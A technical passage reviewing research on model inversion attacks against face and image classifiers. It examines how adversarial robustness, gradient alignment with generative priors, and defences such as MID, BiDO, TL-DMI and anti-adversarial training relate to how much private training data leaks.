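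Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this property to generate images. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to that class's training images and drew a blurry starting image from it. They then followed the gradient of one adversarially trained network to raise the class score. The resulting images were varied and fairly realistic, although the network had learned only to classify. The ImageNet network was only 45% accurate across 1,000 classes, so a robust model can reveal what classes look like without being very accurate.

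The automatic measures of quality disagreed. On ImageNet, the robust network beat BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on the Inception Score (259.0 against 233.1), which rewards images that a separate classifier recognises confidently. It did worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better), which compares generated images with real ones. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the robust network's images are in effect adversarial examples, which can also make other classifiers confident. The same problem could affect attack accuracy, which also depends on a separate classifier's confidence.

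This was not a privacy attack, because the starting images came from the mean and covariance of the training images, which an attacker would not have. The starting images therefore already contained the rough shape and colours of the class. The attack by Mejia and colleagues started from plain grey, so it is better evidence that a robust model's gradients can produce the shape on their own.

A visible gradient may also show something other than the object the class is named after. When Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras, some relied on the background instead of the animal, so following those classifiers' gradients did not sensibly change one animal into the other. A face classifier could likewise rely on hair or lighting if these distinguished the people in its training data.

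### Other routes to robustness

If visible gradients come from robustness itself, other ways of making a model robust should produce them too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with *randomised smoothing*. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times and averages the scores:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + u) ], with u drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

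Averaging a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of an input makes the prediction provably constant within some distance of that input. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier this way, using noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5, and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image. Following these gradients produced images that resembled the target class but often lacked overall coherence. One "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. At σ = 1 the images tended to show a single object, while at σ = 0.25 parts of the object were scattered across the image.

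A classifier trained on noisy images, but not on adversarial examples, also had gradients that show what a class looks like, so adversarial training is not the only way to get them. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proves that training on images with random noise contains a hidden objective that aligns the model's gradients with those of the data distribution.

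The link also seems to work in reverse. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have visible gradients without showing them any altered images. They added a second term to the ordinary loss:

L(x, y) + λ · Σ over classes t of [ 1 − cos( ∇f_t(x), g(x, t) ) ]

Here ∇f_t(x) is the gradient of the score for class t, and g(x, t) is a target direction that should make the image look more like class t. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. For some models, the target direction pointed from the current image towards a training image of class t, or towards the average of all training images of that class. For others, it came from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise.

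The resulting models were about as robust as adversarially trained ones, and more robust when training data was scarce. Adding the new term to adversarial training improved robustness by up to 2.24% against the kind of attack used in training and 5.25% against other attacks.

For model inversion, this reverse link matters as much as the original one. If visible gradients did nothing for robustness, many models could be both fragile and revealing, and robustness would be a poor guide to privacy. The experiments by Ganz and colleagues suggest that the two properties usually occur together. Some of the target directions in those experiments pointed towards training images. A face classifier trained that way would be robust because its gradients lead towards private photographs.

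### Directions that lead away from real images

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. Almost all possible images look like static, and natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface, the *data manifold*, within the space of all possible images. Some small changes to a natural image, such as a slight turn of the head, produce another natural image. The directions of these changes are on-manifold and form the *tangent space* at that image. Directions perpendicular to the tangent space are off-manifold and lead to images that do not occur naturally.

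A model is *off-manifold robust* if its output changes little in those perpendicular directions compared with how much it changes overall. For a small random change u, with off-manifold part u_off, Srinivas and colleagues measure this by the ratio:

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

They also measure the off-manifold share of the gradient, where P projects a vector onto the tangent space:

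‖∇f − P∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

Their first theorem states that the two ratios become equal as u approaches zero. For small u, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f·u. If each component of u has variance σ², the average of (∇f·u)² is σ²‖∇f‖². The off-manifold part of u alone gives σ²‖∇f − P∇f‖², so σ² cancels in their ratio.

So off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients are the same property. The theorem does not explain why robust training, which penalises sensitivity equally in every direction, should produce this property. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference between directions comes from the classification loss. Training can reduce a model's sensitivity to off-manifold changes without lowering accuracy, because no training image lies in those directions, but the model must respond to some on-manifold changes to tell the classes apart. They support this step with experiments but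 have no rigorous proof of it.

They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several methods, including adversarial training and a penalty on the size of the gradient, each at many strengths. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. They measured how visible the gradients were by comparing them with directions from a diffusion model, using a similarity measure designed to match human judgement.

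Without robust training, the classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same, and the gradients became more visible. Beyond a certain strength, the models also lost their sensitivity to on-manifold changes, accuracy fell steeply, and the gradients became less visible. The pattern was similar for each training method, and gradient visibility also rose and then fell on small ImageNet images.

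Srinivas and colleagues call models past this peak excessively robust. If a model's output doesn't depend on the differences between real faces, an attacker can learn little from it about any one of them. This would explain why leakage might rise and then fall as the training budget grows, as the edited images from Rouhsedaghat and colleagues suggested. The worked example shows a cruder version of this limit at ε = 1, where the visible feature disappears along with the rest.

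### What counts as signal

Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into the *signal*, which carries information about its class, and the *distractor*, which is independent of the class. For a face classifier, the signal might include the shape of the nose, and the distractor might be the wall behind the person. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie entirely within the signal. These gradients depend on how likely the image is under each class relative to the others, so the distractor, which is equally likely under all of them, cancels out.

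To test this, they placed a letter "A" next to each handwritten digit. The letter gave no information about which digit was shown. An ordinary network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

They then hypothesize that people find gradients meaningful if and only if the gradients lie within the signal. The worked example is a counterexample. All 401 features carry information about the class, so they all belong to the signal, and the ordinary classifier is the best possible one. Its gradient lies entirely within the signal, yet people cannot see 80% of it. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that real images contain predictive patterns that people cannot see, the hypothesis fails for real images too.

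The experiments may hide this problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and an autoencoder that compresses it to 128 numbers will probably discard faint patterns even if they help to predict the class. The researchers would then have counted those patterns as off-manifold. Their measurements are therefore consistent with robust training removing sensitivity either to meaningless directions or to real but faint patterns. In both cases, what remains of the gradient is easier to see.

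### How a generator filters the gradient

An attack that searches over the latent vector z of a generator G can use only part of the target model's gradient. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect as a projection.

Let J be the matrix that records how each pixel changes with each component of z. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is Jᵀ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker takes a small step of size η against it, and the picture changes by approximately:

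G(z − η·Jᵀ∇L) − G(z) ≈ −η · J Jᵀ ∇L

Every change of this form is a combination of the columns of J, which are the changes the generator can make to its current image. The product J Jᵀ removes any part of the gradient perpendicular to all of these columns, which is the part the generator cannot produce. It is not an exact projection, because it also magnifies changes to which the generator is especially responsive.

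The *generator manifold* is the set of images that the attacker's generator can produce. It differs from the data manifold, which depends on what natural images are like. Robust training may move a model's gradients towards the data manifold, but this helps an attacker only where the generator can produce the relevant features.

To measure the overlap, Peng and colleagues define an *alignment score*, this time with an exact projection P onto the directions that the generator can draw:

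alignment score = ‖P∇L‖ / ‖∇L‖

The score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection. It is 1 if the generator can produce the whole gradient and 0 if it can produce none of it. The square of the score is the share of the gradient's squared length that the projection keeps. Even random noise scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of latent components in the generator and d is the number of pixel values in a picture.

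Peng and colleagues measured the score during attacks on ordinary face classifiers and found that it stayed only slightly above the level for random noise throughout, while the target model's confidence rose steadily. Most of an ordinary model's gradient is therefore useless to the attacker, and the attack relies on the small remainder.

### Why a good prior narrows the gap

If the attacker in the worked example has a generator that can change only the visible feature, the robust classifier has an alignment score of 1, the ordinary classifier scores √0.2 = 0.45, and random noise scores √(1/401) = 0.05. But after the projection, the robust and ordinary gradients point in the same direction. They may differ in length, but the attacker can make up for that with a larger step.

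A good generative prior should therefore help an attacker more against an ordinary model than against a robust one, whose gradient needs less filtering. This would explain why Mejia and colleagues, whose main attacks had no generator, found such a striking contrast between the two, and it predicts a smaller difference for modern attacks on faces. If a classifier relies only on faint features, its score is 0 and a prior can't filter a face out of its gradient, because the gradient doesn't contain one.

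Real generators are less selective than the one in the example. A face generator also produces skin texture and fine hair, and Smith and colleagues note that its pictures can contain predictive patterns that mean nothing to people. The search can use these patterns to raise the class score without improving the likeness. A prior should therefore narrow the gap between robust and ordinary models without closing it.

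Attackers can also improve the gradient themselves. Peng and colleagues took an existing attack and averaged its gradients over 50 altered copies of the current picture, so that random parts cancelled and consistent parts remained. When the alteration is random noise, this is nearly the same calculation that Kaur and colleagues used for smoothed classifiers, but on a model that had not been made robust. Against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, noise raised attack accuracy from 81.51% to 83.76%, while small crops, flips and rotations raised it to 93.76%. Peng and colleagues suggest that noise helps less because an ordinary model has not been trained on noisy pictures and is less confident on them.

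### Training a model to be easier to invert

These results concern the attacker's side. To test whether alignment makes a *model* more vulnerable, Peng and colleagues changed the model instead. They continued to train an ordinary face classifier with a loss that also rewarded gradients for lying within an estimated data manifold:

L(x, y) − β · ‖P∇F‖ / ‖∇F‖

Here F is the sum of the model's raw scores and β sets the strength of the reward. The projection P came from the image decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attack used a different generator, so the training did not tailor the model to the attacker's manifold. The researchers attacked the original model and three increasingly aligned versions, using 64-by-64-pixel images of faces.

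| Model | Alignment score in training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Distance to nearest private images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% | 1452 |
| A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% | 1414 |
| B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% | 1408 |
| C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% | 1614 |

Models A and B leaked more than the original even though they were less accurate. This goes against the argument in *The Secret Revealer* that more accurate models leak more, and suggests that alignment affects leakage separately from accuracy. Peng and colleagues also compared models of differing accuracy and found that their alignment scores hardly varied, so alignment is not just another measure of accuracy.

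But the effect is small. Model B's alignment score is almost double the original's, yet attack accuracy rose by less than three percentage points. Model C has the highest alignment and leaked the least. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its lower accuracy, since a model that recognises people less well has less information to leak. That is plausible, but alignment and accuracy changed together in every version, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. The results support a modest effect over a limited range, not a rule that more alignment always means more leakage.

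### Alignment in robust face classifiers

Peng and colleagues trained for alignment directly, so their experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training has the same effect on high-resolution face classifiers. Smith and colleagues measured this by running the Plug and Play Attack on undefended and adversarially trained models and averaging 450 alignment scores for each attack. The budgets here are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8/255.

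| Dataset and network | Undefended | Smaller training budget | Larger training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 0.144 | 0.420 (ε = 0.01) | 0.393 (ε = 0.031) |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-169 | 0.220 | 0.490 (ε = 0.01) | 0.408 (ε = 0.031) |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 0.158 | 0.447 (ε = 0.0025) | 0.514 (ε = 0.01) |
| CelebA, DenseNet-169 | 0.214 | 0.481 (ε = 0.0025) | 0.512 (ε = 0.01) |

The adversarially trained models scored about two to three times as high as the undefended ones in every case. Smith and colleagues also tested nine defences and a common form of data augmentation, but no model without adversarial training scored above 0.242. Models from anti-adversarial training, which rewards reliance on non-robust features, scored between 0.018 and 0.031. The worked example predicts this order.

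The scores also fit the peak that Srinivas and colleagues found. Alignment rose on CelebA when the budget increased from 0.0025 to 0.01, and fell on FaceScrub when it increased from 0.01 to 0.031. Both network designs show this pattern, but it is only weak evidence because each dataset has just two budgets, and the pairs differ between datasets.

Even a robust model's gradient lies mostly outside what the generator can produce. Its score of 0.420 means that about 18% of the squared gradient remains after the projection, compared with 2% for the undefended model, which scores 0.144.

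Plots of the gradients give the same impression. In the adversarially trained models, the gradients trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. Among the other models, the more robust ones generally have gradients with more recognisable structure.

### Why alignment predicts leakage poorly

Models with higher alignment scores tended to leak more, but the relationship was weak, which suggests that the score does not capture everything that matters. Smith and colleagues fitted a regression of attack accuracy on the score for 16 models and then applied it to 32 others. The pseudo-R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.244 for the fitted models and 0.085 for the others.

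Some of the exceptions are large. Among ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub, the standard attack was 82.3% accurate against the undefended model but only 67.6% and 43.0% accurate against the adversarially trained models, which had much higher alignment. The latter two figures depend heavily on the choice of evaluator. A model with negative label smoothing, a defence that makes a classifier overconfident, had an alignment score of 0.216 and gradients that clearly showed a face, but attack accuracy was only 10.5%. Trap-MID, a defence that plants a decoy pattern for the attack to find, had the lowest alignment score, 0.011, but attack accuracy was still 40.1%.

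This is partly because the score measures the share of the gradient that the generator can draw, whether or not that part relates to the person's identity. A gradient that only changed the lighting or the hairstyle could score highly and reveal little. The score also doesn't measure how well the attack uses the gradient. With negative label smoothing, the gradients contained a face, but the attack failed to exploit them with the standard loss and step size.

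Smith and colleagues point out that the score also depends on the attack, including its generator, loss and optimiser and the picture it has reached. If an attack takes a bad path, the score measures alignment along that path, and another attack on the same model might find much better gradients. Alignment is therefore more useful for explaining how an attack extracts a face than for ranking models by how much they leak. Smith and colleagues ranked models more successfully by adversarial robustness, which they could measure without running an inversion attack.

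## Correlation between robustness and leakage across defended models

The idea of predicting leakage from robustness came from research on privacy defences. Torp and colleagues studied why some defences against model inversion work. They concluded that the defended models leaked less because they relied more on non-robust features, and that the usual explanation was wrong. Their evidence includes a comparison of existing defences, none of which involves adversarial training.

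### Three defences that aim to store less

MID, the oldest of the defences, penalises a classifier during training for the mutual information between the input and the prediction, which measures how much the prediction reveals about the image. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020) reasoned in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* that attackers exploit the correlation between a model's inputs and outputs. Calculating mutual information for a deep network takes too much computation, so MID adds a layer that produces a random encoding of each image and penalises an estimate of how much that encoding reveals.

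BiDO applies a similar penalty to several internal layers. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, pointed out that MID's penalty conflicts with the aim of training, since a useful prediction has to depend on the picture. They therefore added a reward for dependence between the internal layers and the correct label:

L + λₓ · Σ d(X, Z_j) − λ_y · Σ d(Z_j, Y)

Here L is the ordinary loss, X the images, Y the labels, Z_j the output of the j-th internal layer, and d a measure of statistical dependence.

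For TL-DMI, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Robustness*, started with a network trained on public images, froze its early layers, and trained only the later ones on the private images, without changing the loss function. They hypothesized that a model with fewer weights trained on private images holds less private information.

All three defences are based on the assumption that a model leaks because it holds too much information about its training images. Torp and colleagues tested this assumption in three ways.

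### Dependence and leakage do not move together

BiDO usually measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. The calculation starts with a batch of images and records how similar each pair is, first as pictures and then inside the network. HSIC is high when the same pairs are similar in both records. Formally, it is the squared size of the covariance between nonlinear transformations φ and ψ of the two:

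HSIC(X, Z) = ‖ E[φ(X)ψ(Z)ᵀ] − E[φ(X)] · E[ψ(Z)]ᵀ ‖²

With suitable transformations, it is zero only if X and Z are independent.

Torp and colleagues measured HSIC after each of the four main blocks of ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. In the undefended model, HSIC was between 71.7 and 72.7, and the Plug and Play Attack was 88.2% accurate. TL-DMI cut attack accuracy to 19.0% but left HSIC between 71.7 and 72.9. BiDO is meant to lower HSIC, but its values were slightly higher, at about 73.7 in every block. MID was a partial exception, as its HSIC fell to 62.0 in the last block.

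They then lowered HSIC deliberately by removing BiDO's reward term and using a much weaker penalty. In the first three blocks, HSIC dropped to between 1.3 and 9.3, yet attack accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 78.0% for BiDO's usual settings.

This is good evidence that BiDO does not work by its proposed mechanism, but it doesn't rule out the broader idea. HSIC in the last block, which is closest to the prediction, was still 71.8 in the modified model, so the information an attacker needs may have remained there. The values for very different models are also so close that the estimate may be near its ceiling, where it would register little change.

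Peng and colleagues' BiDO experiments contain a similar hint. On CelebA, training with the HSIC reward but not the HSIC penalty cut attack accuracy from 62.7% to 27.5%, slightly lower than the 31.4% with both terms. The resulting model was also much less accurate, at 64.7% compared with 85.3% for ordinary training, and that alone could explain some of the fall in attack accuracy.

### A model that memorised everything

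If stored information causes leakage, a model that has memorised its training set should be easy to invert. Torp and colleagues shuffled the FaceScrub labels at random, so that the faces in a class had nothing in common, and trained a ResNet-152 until it reached 99.6% accuracy on the shuffled labels. It could only have done this by memorising individual images, and it classified 0.1% of test images correctly.

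The Plug and Play Attack failed on this model. The average FaceNet distance between a reconstruction and the nearest training image in the class was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a model trained on the correct labels. A smaller network, ResNet-18, gave almost the same result (1.251 and 0.781).

Memorisation is not enough to make this kind of attack work. The attack looks for a likeness shared by all the images in a class, and a shuffled class has none because it contains dozens of different people. The experiment therefore does not show that the memorised photographs were safe from an attack that targets individual records.

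### A model that saw 2% of each picture

At the opposite extreme, Torp and colleagues trained a model on images with 97.8% of their pixels removed, and it still recognised 91.0% of test faces. To choose which pixels to keep, they first trained a classifier with an adjustable weight on each pixel position and a penalty that pushed the less useful weights to zero. They then discarded that classifier, blacked out the rejected positions in every training image, and trained the final model on the masked images.

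| ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, fully trained | 95.8% | 88.1% | 0.781 |
| Undefended, training stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 0.852 |
| 97.8% of pixels deleted | 91.0% | 59.2% | 0.819 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 16.3% | 1.072 |

The fairest comparison is with the undefended model that stopped training early, since less accurate models tend to leak less anyway. Deleting the pixels lowered attack accuracy by only about four percentage points, and the defended model leaked slightly more as measured by FaceNet distance. The drop in attack accuracy was somewhat larger for ResNet-18, from 62.0% to 54.6%.

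Torp and colleagues credit the generative prior for the attack's ability to recover a face that the target model had hardly seen. The attack needs the target model only to identify the right face, and the generator fills in the skin, hair and everything between the surviving pixels. The generator had trained on photographs of other people, so it could not have memorized the faces in FaceScrub.

The surviving 2.2% of a 224 by 224 image is also still about 1,100 pixels. Spread evenly, they would form a thumbnail about 33 pixels square, which can show a good deal of a face. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so deleting a pixel doesn't delete all the information about it. The experiment therefore shows that the number of pixels a model receives is a poor guide to leakage, but not that a model can leak information it never received.

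It does expose a gap in some mathematical privacy guarantees. These set a lower limit on the variance of any *unbiased* estimate of the training data, meaning one that is right on average. The deleted pixels had no effect on the model, so no unbiased estimate of them exists, and by this standard they are perfectly protected. But an attack with a generative prior is biased towards plausible faces, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Torp and colleagues suggest that guarantees covering biased estimates may be more useful here.

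The three tests suggest that stored information, at least as measured by HSIC or the number of visible pixels, is a weak explanation of leakage, but they don't identify a better one.

### Changes smaller than one step of brightness

Torp and colleagues tested each model against adversarial examples by running AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images, then compared robust accuracy with leakage. At the standard budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, the comparison was useless because almost every model had a robust accuracy of zero, and the highest was 0.4%.

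They therefore used budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the largest budget is about two-thirds of a step and the smallest is about a four-hundredth. Robust accuracy at these budgets is meant to measure how much a model relies on very faint patterns. It has little to do with practical security, because an attacker could not save such small changes in an ordinary image file.

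At the two larger budgets, the ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub rank in the same order by robustness as by leakage:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | ε = 0.00001 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.0025 | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8% | 96.0% | 89.9% | 12.2% | 88.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 92.3% | 84.7% | 12.1% | 78.0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 92.8% | 77.0% | 0.6% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 86.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

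TL-DMI is the most striking case. It recognises 91.1% of unaltered faces, but changes of an eighth of a brightness step can make it misidentify every validation image.

The pattern is less consistent on CelebA. At a budget of 0.0025, both MID models were more robust than the undefended models of the same design (13.9% compared with 5.0%, and 16.8% compared with 8.4%), yet both leaked less.

### The regression

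To combine these comparisons, Torp and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 18 models. These were undefended, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI models for each combination of two datasets and two network designs, plus two CelebA models with a milder version of TL-DMI that freezes one layer fewer. The equation was:

attack accuracy = β₀ + β₁·A(0) + β₂·A(0.0025) + β₃·A(0.0005) + β₄·A(0.00001) + error

A(ε) is the model's robust accuracy at budget ε, and A(0) is its accuracy on unaltered images, or *clean accuracy*. The study also fitted a beta regression, which suits outcomes that must lie between 0 and 1. It replaces the left-hand side with the logarithm of the odds, so its predictions level off near 0% and 100%.

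Both the linear regression (adjusted R² of 0.934) and the beta regression (pseudo-R² of 0.952) fitted the data very well. Their predictions of attack accuracy were off by four to five percentage points on average. Clean accuracy explained 42.5% of the variation on its own, but added almost nothing once robust accuracy was included.

Torp and colleagues then turned the coefficients into the cost of privacy, meaning the loss of robust accuracy that goes with one percentage point less leakage:

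| Budget | Linear coefficient (95% interval) | Robust accuracy lost per point of leakage, beta regression (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 2.30 (0.70 to 3.90) | 0.31 points (0.24 to 0.45) |
| 0.0005 | 0.21 (−0.02 to 0.45) | 5.4 points (2.9 to 58.3) |
| 0.00001 | 0.80 (0.02 to 1.57) | 0.91 points (0.60 to 1.93) |

These costs are easy to misread. Each is the inverse of a slope:

cost = 1 / ( β · μ · (1 − μ) )

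where β is the beta regression's coefficient and μ is the level of leakage. At a budget of 0.0025, β is 12.8. If leakage is around 50%, one point of robust accuracy goes with 12.8 × 0.25 = 3.2 points of leakage, and the inverse is 0.31. A large cost therefore means a *weak* relationship. The figure of 5.4 does not show that privacy is especially expensive at 0.0005. It shows that robust accuracy at that budget says little about leakage once the other predictors are in the equation. The interval stretches to 58.3 because the slope could be close to zero, and in the linear regression the interval includes zero.

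The number of points lost also depends on a model's starting leakage. At 10% leakage, the same coefficient of 12.8 gives a loss of 0.87 points instead of 0.31.

Each estimated loss also assumes that robust accuracy changes at only one budget, which rarely happens. If it fell equally at all three budgets, the beta regression would imply a loss of only about 0.22 points at each budget for every point of leakage.

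### Eighteen models, four ways of training

A fit of 0.95 is less impressive when the regression estimates five coefficients from 18 models. The models are also not independent tests, because they come from only four training methods. Torp and colleagues report 56 versions of the regression, with different predictors, outcomes and assumptions, but these reuse the same small sets of models and so add little independent evidence.

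The predictors also overlap. At a budget of 0.0005, the six TL-DMI models have robust accuracies between 0% and 14.6%, while all the others reach at least 39.4%, so robust accuracy at this budget mostly indicates whether a model uses TL-DMI. Among the other 12 models, robust accuracy has a correlation of 0.88 with attack accuracy, but clean accuracy has one nearly as high, at 0.82. Most of the evidence that robustness matters separately from clean accuracy therefore comes from a single defence, TL-DMI, whose models are fairly accurate but very fragile, and leak little.

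Clean accuracy and robust accuracy at 0.00001 are even harder to separate, because they differ by less than five percentage points for every model without MID. A regression with two nearly identical predictors can split the effect between them in many ways, so the interval for clean accuracy is wide, from −1.04 to 1.02 in the linear version. That interval is compatible with both no effect and a substantial one, so it doesn't refute the argument in *The Secret Revealer* that more accurate models leak more.

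These two predictors differ mainly on the two MID models trained on CelebA, where the gap is 23 and 27 points, and the robust accuracy of those models may be misleading. On the ResNet-18 version, each of AutoAttack's four attacks left accuracy at about 65% at the smallest budget, but only 46.4% of images were still classified correctly under all four. For the undefended model, the separate and combined figures were practically the same. MID's random layer is a likely reason for the difference. If the model's prediction for the same image varies between attempts, different images will fail each attack by chance, and the combined figure will partly measure this noise instead of reliance on non-robust features.

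Differences between datasets could also contribute, since FaceScrub models are generally both more accurate and leakier than CelebA models. When Torp and colleagues regressed leakage on clean accuracy and dataset instead of robust accuracy, the adjusted R² was only 0.44. It was 0.35 with network design in place of dataset. Robust accuracy is therefore the better single explanation, but they do not report a regression that includes both robust accuracy and dataset, which would be a more direct check.

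The strength of the relationship also depends on the attack. Torp and colleagues repeated the analysis with IF-GMI, a stronger attack that searches the generator's intermediate features as well as its latent vectors. The adjusted R² fell from 0.934 to 0.628 in the linear regression, and the pseudo-R² from 0.952 to 0.837 in the beta regression. In the beta regression, the coefficient for robust accuracy at 0.0025 was still clearly positive, but the coefficient at 0.0005 was indistinguishable from zero. Attack accuracy against the undefended FaceScrub models was above 98%, which leaves little room for differences among the leakiest models.

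### The defences left out

Torp and colleagues excluded defences that interfere with the attacker's gradients, such as negative label smoothing, Trap-MID and RoLSS. RoLSS removes a shortcut connection in the last stage of the network that helps gradients flow back to the image. The exclusion is sensible because low attack accuracy against such a model may mean only that the attacker's search failed.

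A separate regression covered models with negative label smoothing and two versions of RoLSS. None of its coefficients was distinguishable from zero, and the adjusted R² was 0.355. The pseudo-R² was higher, at 0.727, but it was already 0.718 with clean accuracy alone, so robust accuracy added almost no explanatory power for these models.

Torp and colleagues had predicted this difference between the two groups. However, they selected the group of defences for which the relationship holds, and that selection depends on a judgement about how each defence works. They argue that the inventors of MID, BiDO and TL-DMI misunderstood their own defences, so the inventors of some of the excluded defences may also have misunderstood theirs.

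### What this implies for adversarially trained models

None of the 18 models had undergone adversarial training. The highest robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0025 was 19.4%, and all the models had almost no robust accuracy at 0.031. The regression therefore compares only models with low robustness.

Extending the linear regression to robust models gives impossible predictions. Suppose an adversarially trained model has a robust accuracy of 80% at 0.0025 and otherwise matches the undefended ResNet-152, whose robust accuracy is 12.2%. The linear regression would predict an attack accuracy 156 percentage points higher than the undefended model's 88.2%. The beta regression, which cannot exceed 100%, would predict almost exactly 100%. Smith and colleagues later applied the published beta coefficients to a wider set of models, including adversarially trained ones that leaked far less than predicted,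 and the pseudo-R² fell to 0.317.

The correlation is more useful as a test of the theory. In the worked example, a classifier that relies more on faint features is less robust and leaks less. Robustness and leakage should therefore fall together even among models that are not robust, as they did for most of these defences. This result supports the link between features and leakage in models with low robustness.

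Leakage could instead level off or fall at high levels of robustness, as the results of Srinivas and colleagues on excessively robust models suggest. The 18 models could not show such a turning point.

Even among fragile models, the defences change accuracy, internal layers and the randomness of predictions as well as robustness, and any of these could affect leakage. Torp and colleagues acknowledge that the regressions do not prove causation, so they ran a randomised experiment in which they deliberately made models less robust.

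## An experiment that makes models less robust on purpose

In adversarial training, the developer alters a picture of one person until the model mistakes it for someone else, then trains the model to give the right name anyway. Torp and colleagues instead trained the model to give the other person's name, which they call *anti-adversarial training*. The altered picture still shows the original face, so the model can learn to give that name only by relying on the tiny alteration and ignoring the face.

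### The training procedure

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a training image x with correct class y, and pick a wrong class y′ at random.
2. Use projected gradient descent on the current weights to find a change δ, within a small budget, that makes the model answer y′.
3. Compute the ordinary loss for the unaltered image with label y, and the loss for the altered image with label y′.
4. Multiply the loss for the altered image by a weight λ, add it to the ordinary loss, and update the model's weights to lower the sum.

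The full objective is:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ · min over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y′) ], where y′ ≠ y

Because this formula has an inner minimum, the search for δ and the weight update both lower the same loss, so they reinforce each other. Once the model responds slightly to a faint pattern, the search finds that pattern and the update strengthens the response. Adversarial training has an inner maximum instead, so its search raises the loss that the weight update lowers.

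If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, relying on visible features raises the model's loss more, because the face in the altered image is y's but the label is y′. Torp and colleagues kept the ordinary loss because they considered it infeasible to recognise faces accurately from non-robust features alone. Their values of λ were small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.125. The budget was also small, at 0.00015 for the main model, about a two-hundredth of the usual 0.031.

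The effect of λ is easy to calculate for a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose that training maximises the average margin (the raw score times the label) for a fixed overall size of the weights. Per unit of weight, a feature with mean m adds m to the margin on unaltered inputs. On altered inputs, where the label is reversed, it adds ε − m. The best weight is therefore proportional to:

m + λ(ε − m)

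Features with a mean below ε gain weight, and those with a mean above ε lose it. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the visible feature's weight falls from 1 to 0.6 and each faint feature's rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The visible feature's share of the squared gradient drops from 20% to 3.8%, while accuracy drops only from 98.7% to 98.5%.

### Ten models

Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub, randomly assigning five to λ = 0.04 and five to λ = 0. The Plug and Play Attack was 84% accurate against the ordinary models (λ = 0) and 6.5% against the treated ones (λ = 0.04). The 95% interval for the difference is 77.8 ± 2.9 percentage points. The average FaceNet distance was 0.786 for the ordinary models and 1.216 for the treated ones, close to the 1.249 for the model that had memorised shuffled labels.

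Random assignment matters less here than in a medical trial because these models shared a design and a training set, while patients differ before treatment begins. The experiment is convincing mainly because it repeats one deliberate change several times and gets nearly the same result each time. The narrow interval reflects variation between training runs, not between datasets or networks.

The groups may have differed in more than λ. Torp and colleagues usually train anti-adversarial models with a lower initial learning rate than ordinary models (0.0004 compared with 0.001) and use a different rule for choosing which version of the model to keep. If they trained the control models with the ordinary recipe, the groups also differed in these two ways. Neither difference seems likely to explain the 78-point gap.

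Lower accuracy at recognising faces doesn't explain the gap either. The main anti-adversarially trained model recognises 93.9% of test faces, more than the undefended model that stopped training early, yet the attack is 5.8% accurate against it, compared with 63.4% against the undefended model.

### Changing the weight λ

Torp and colleagues also trained the same network with other values of λ:

| λ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.00001 |
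|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary model) | 95.8% | 88.2% | 96.0% |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 9.9% | 30.7% |
| 0.04 | 93.9% | 5.8% | 11.9% |
| 0.06 | 93.1% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 0.10 | 92.1% | 6.4% | 14.6% |
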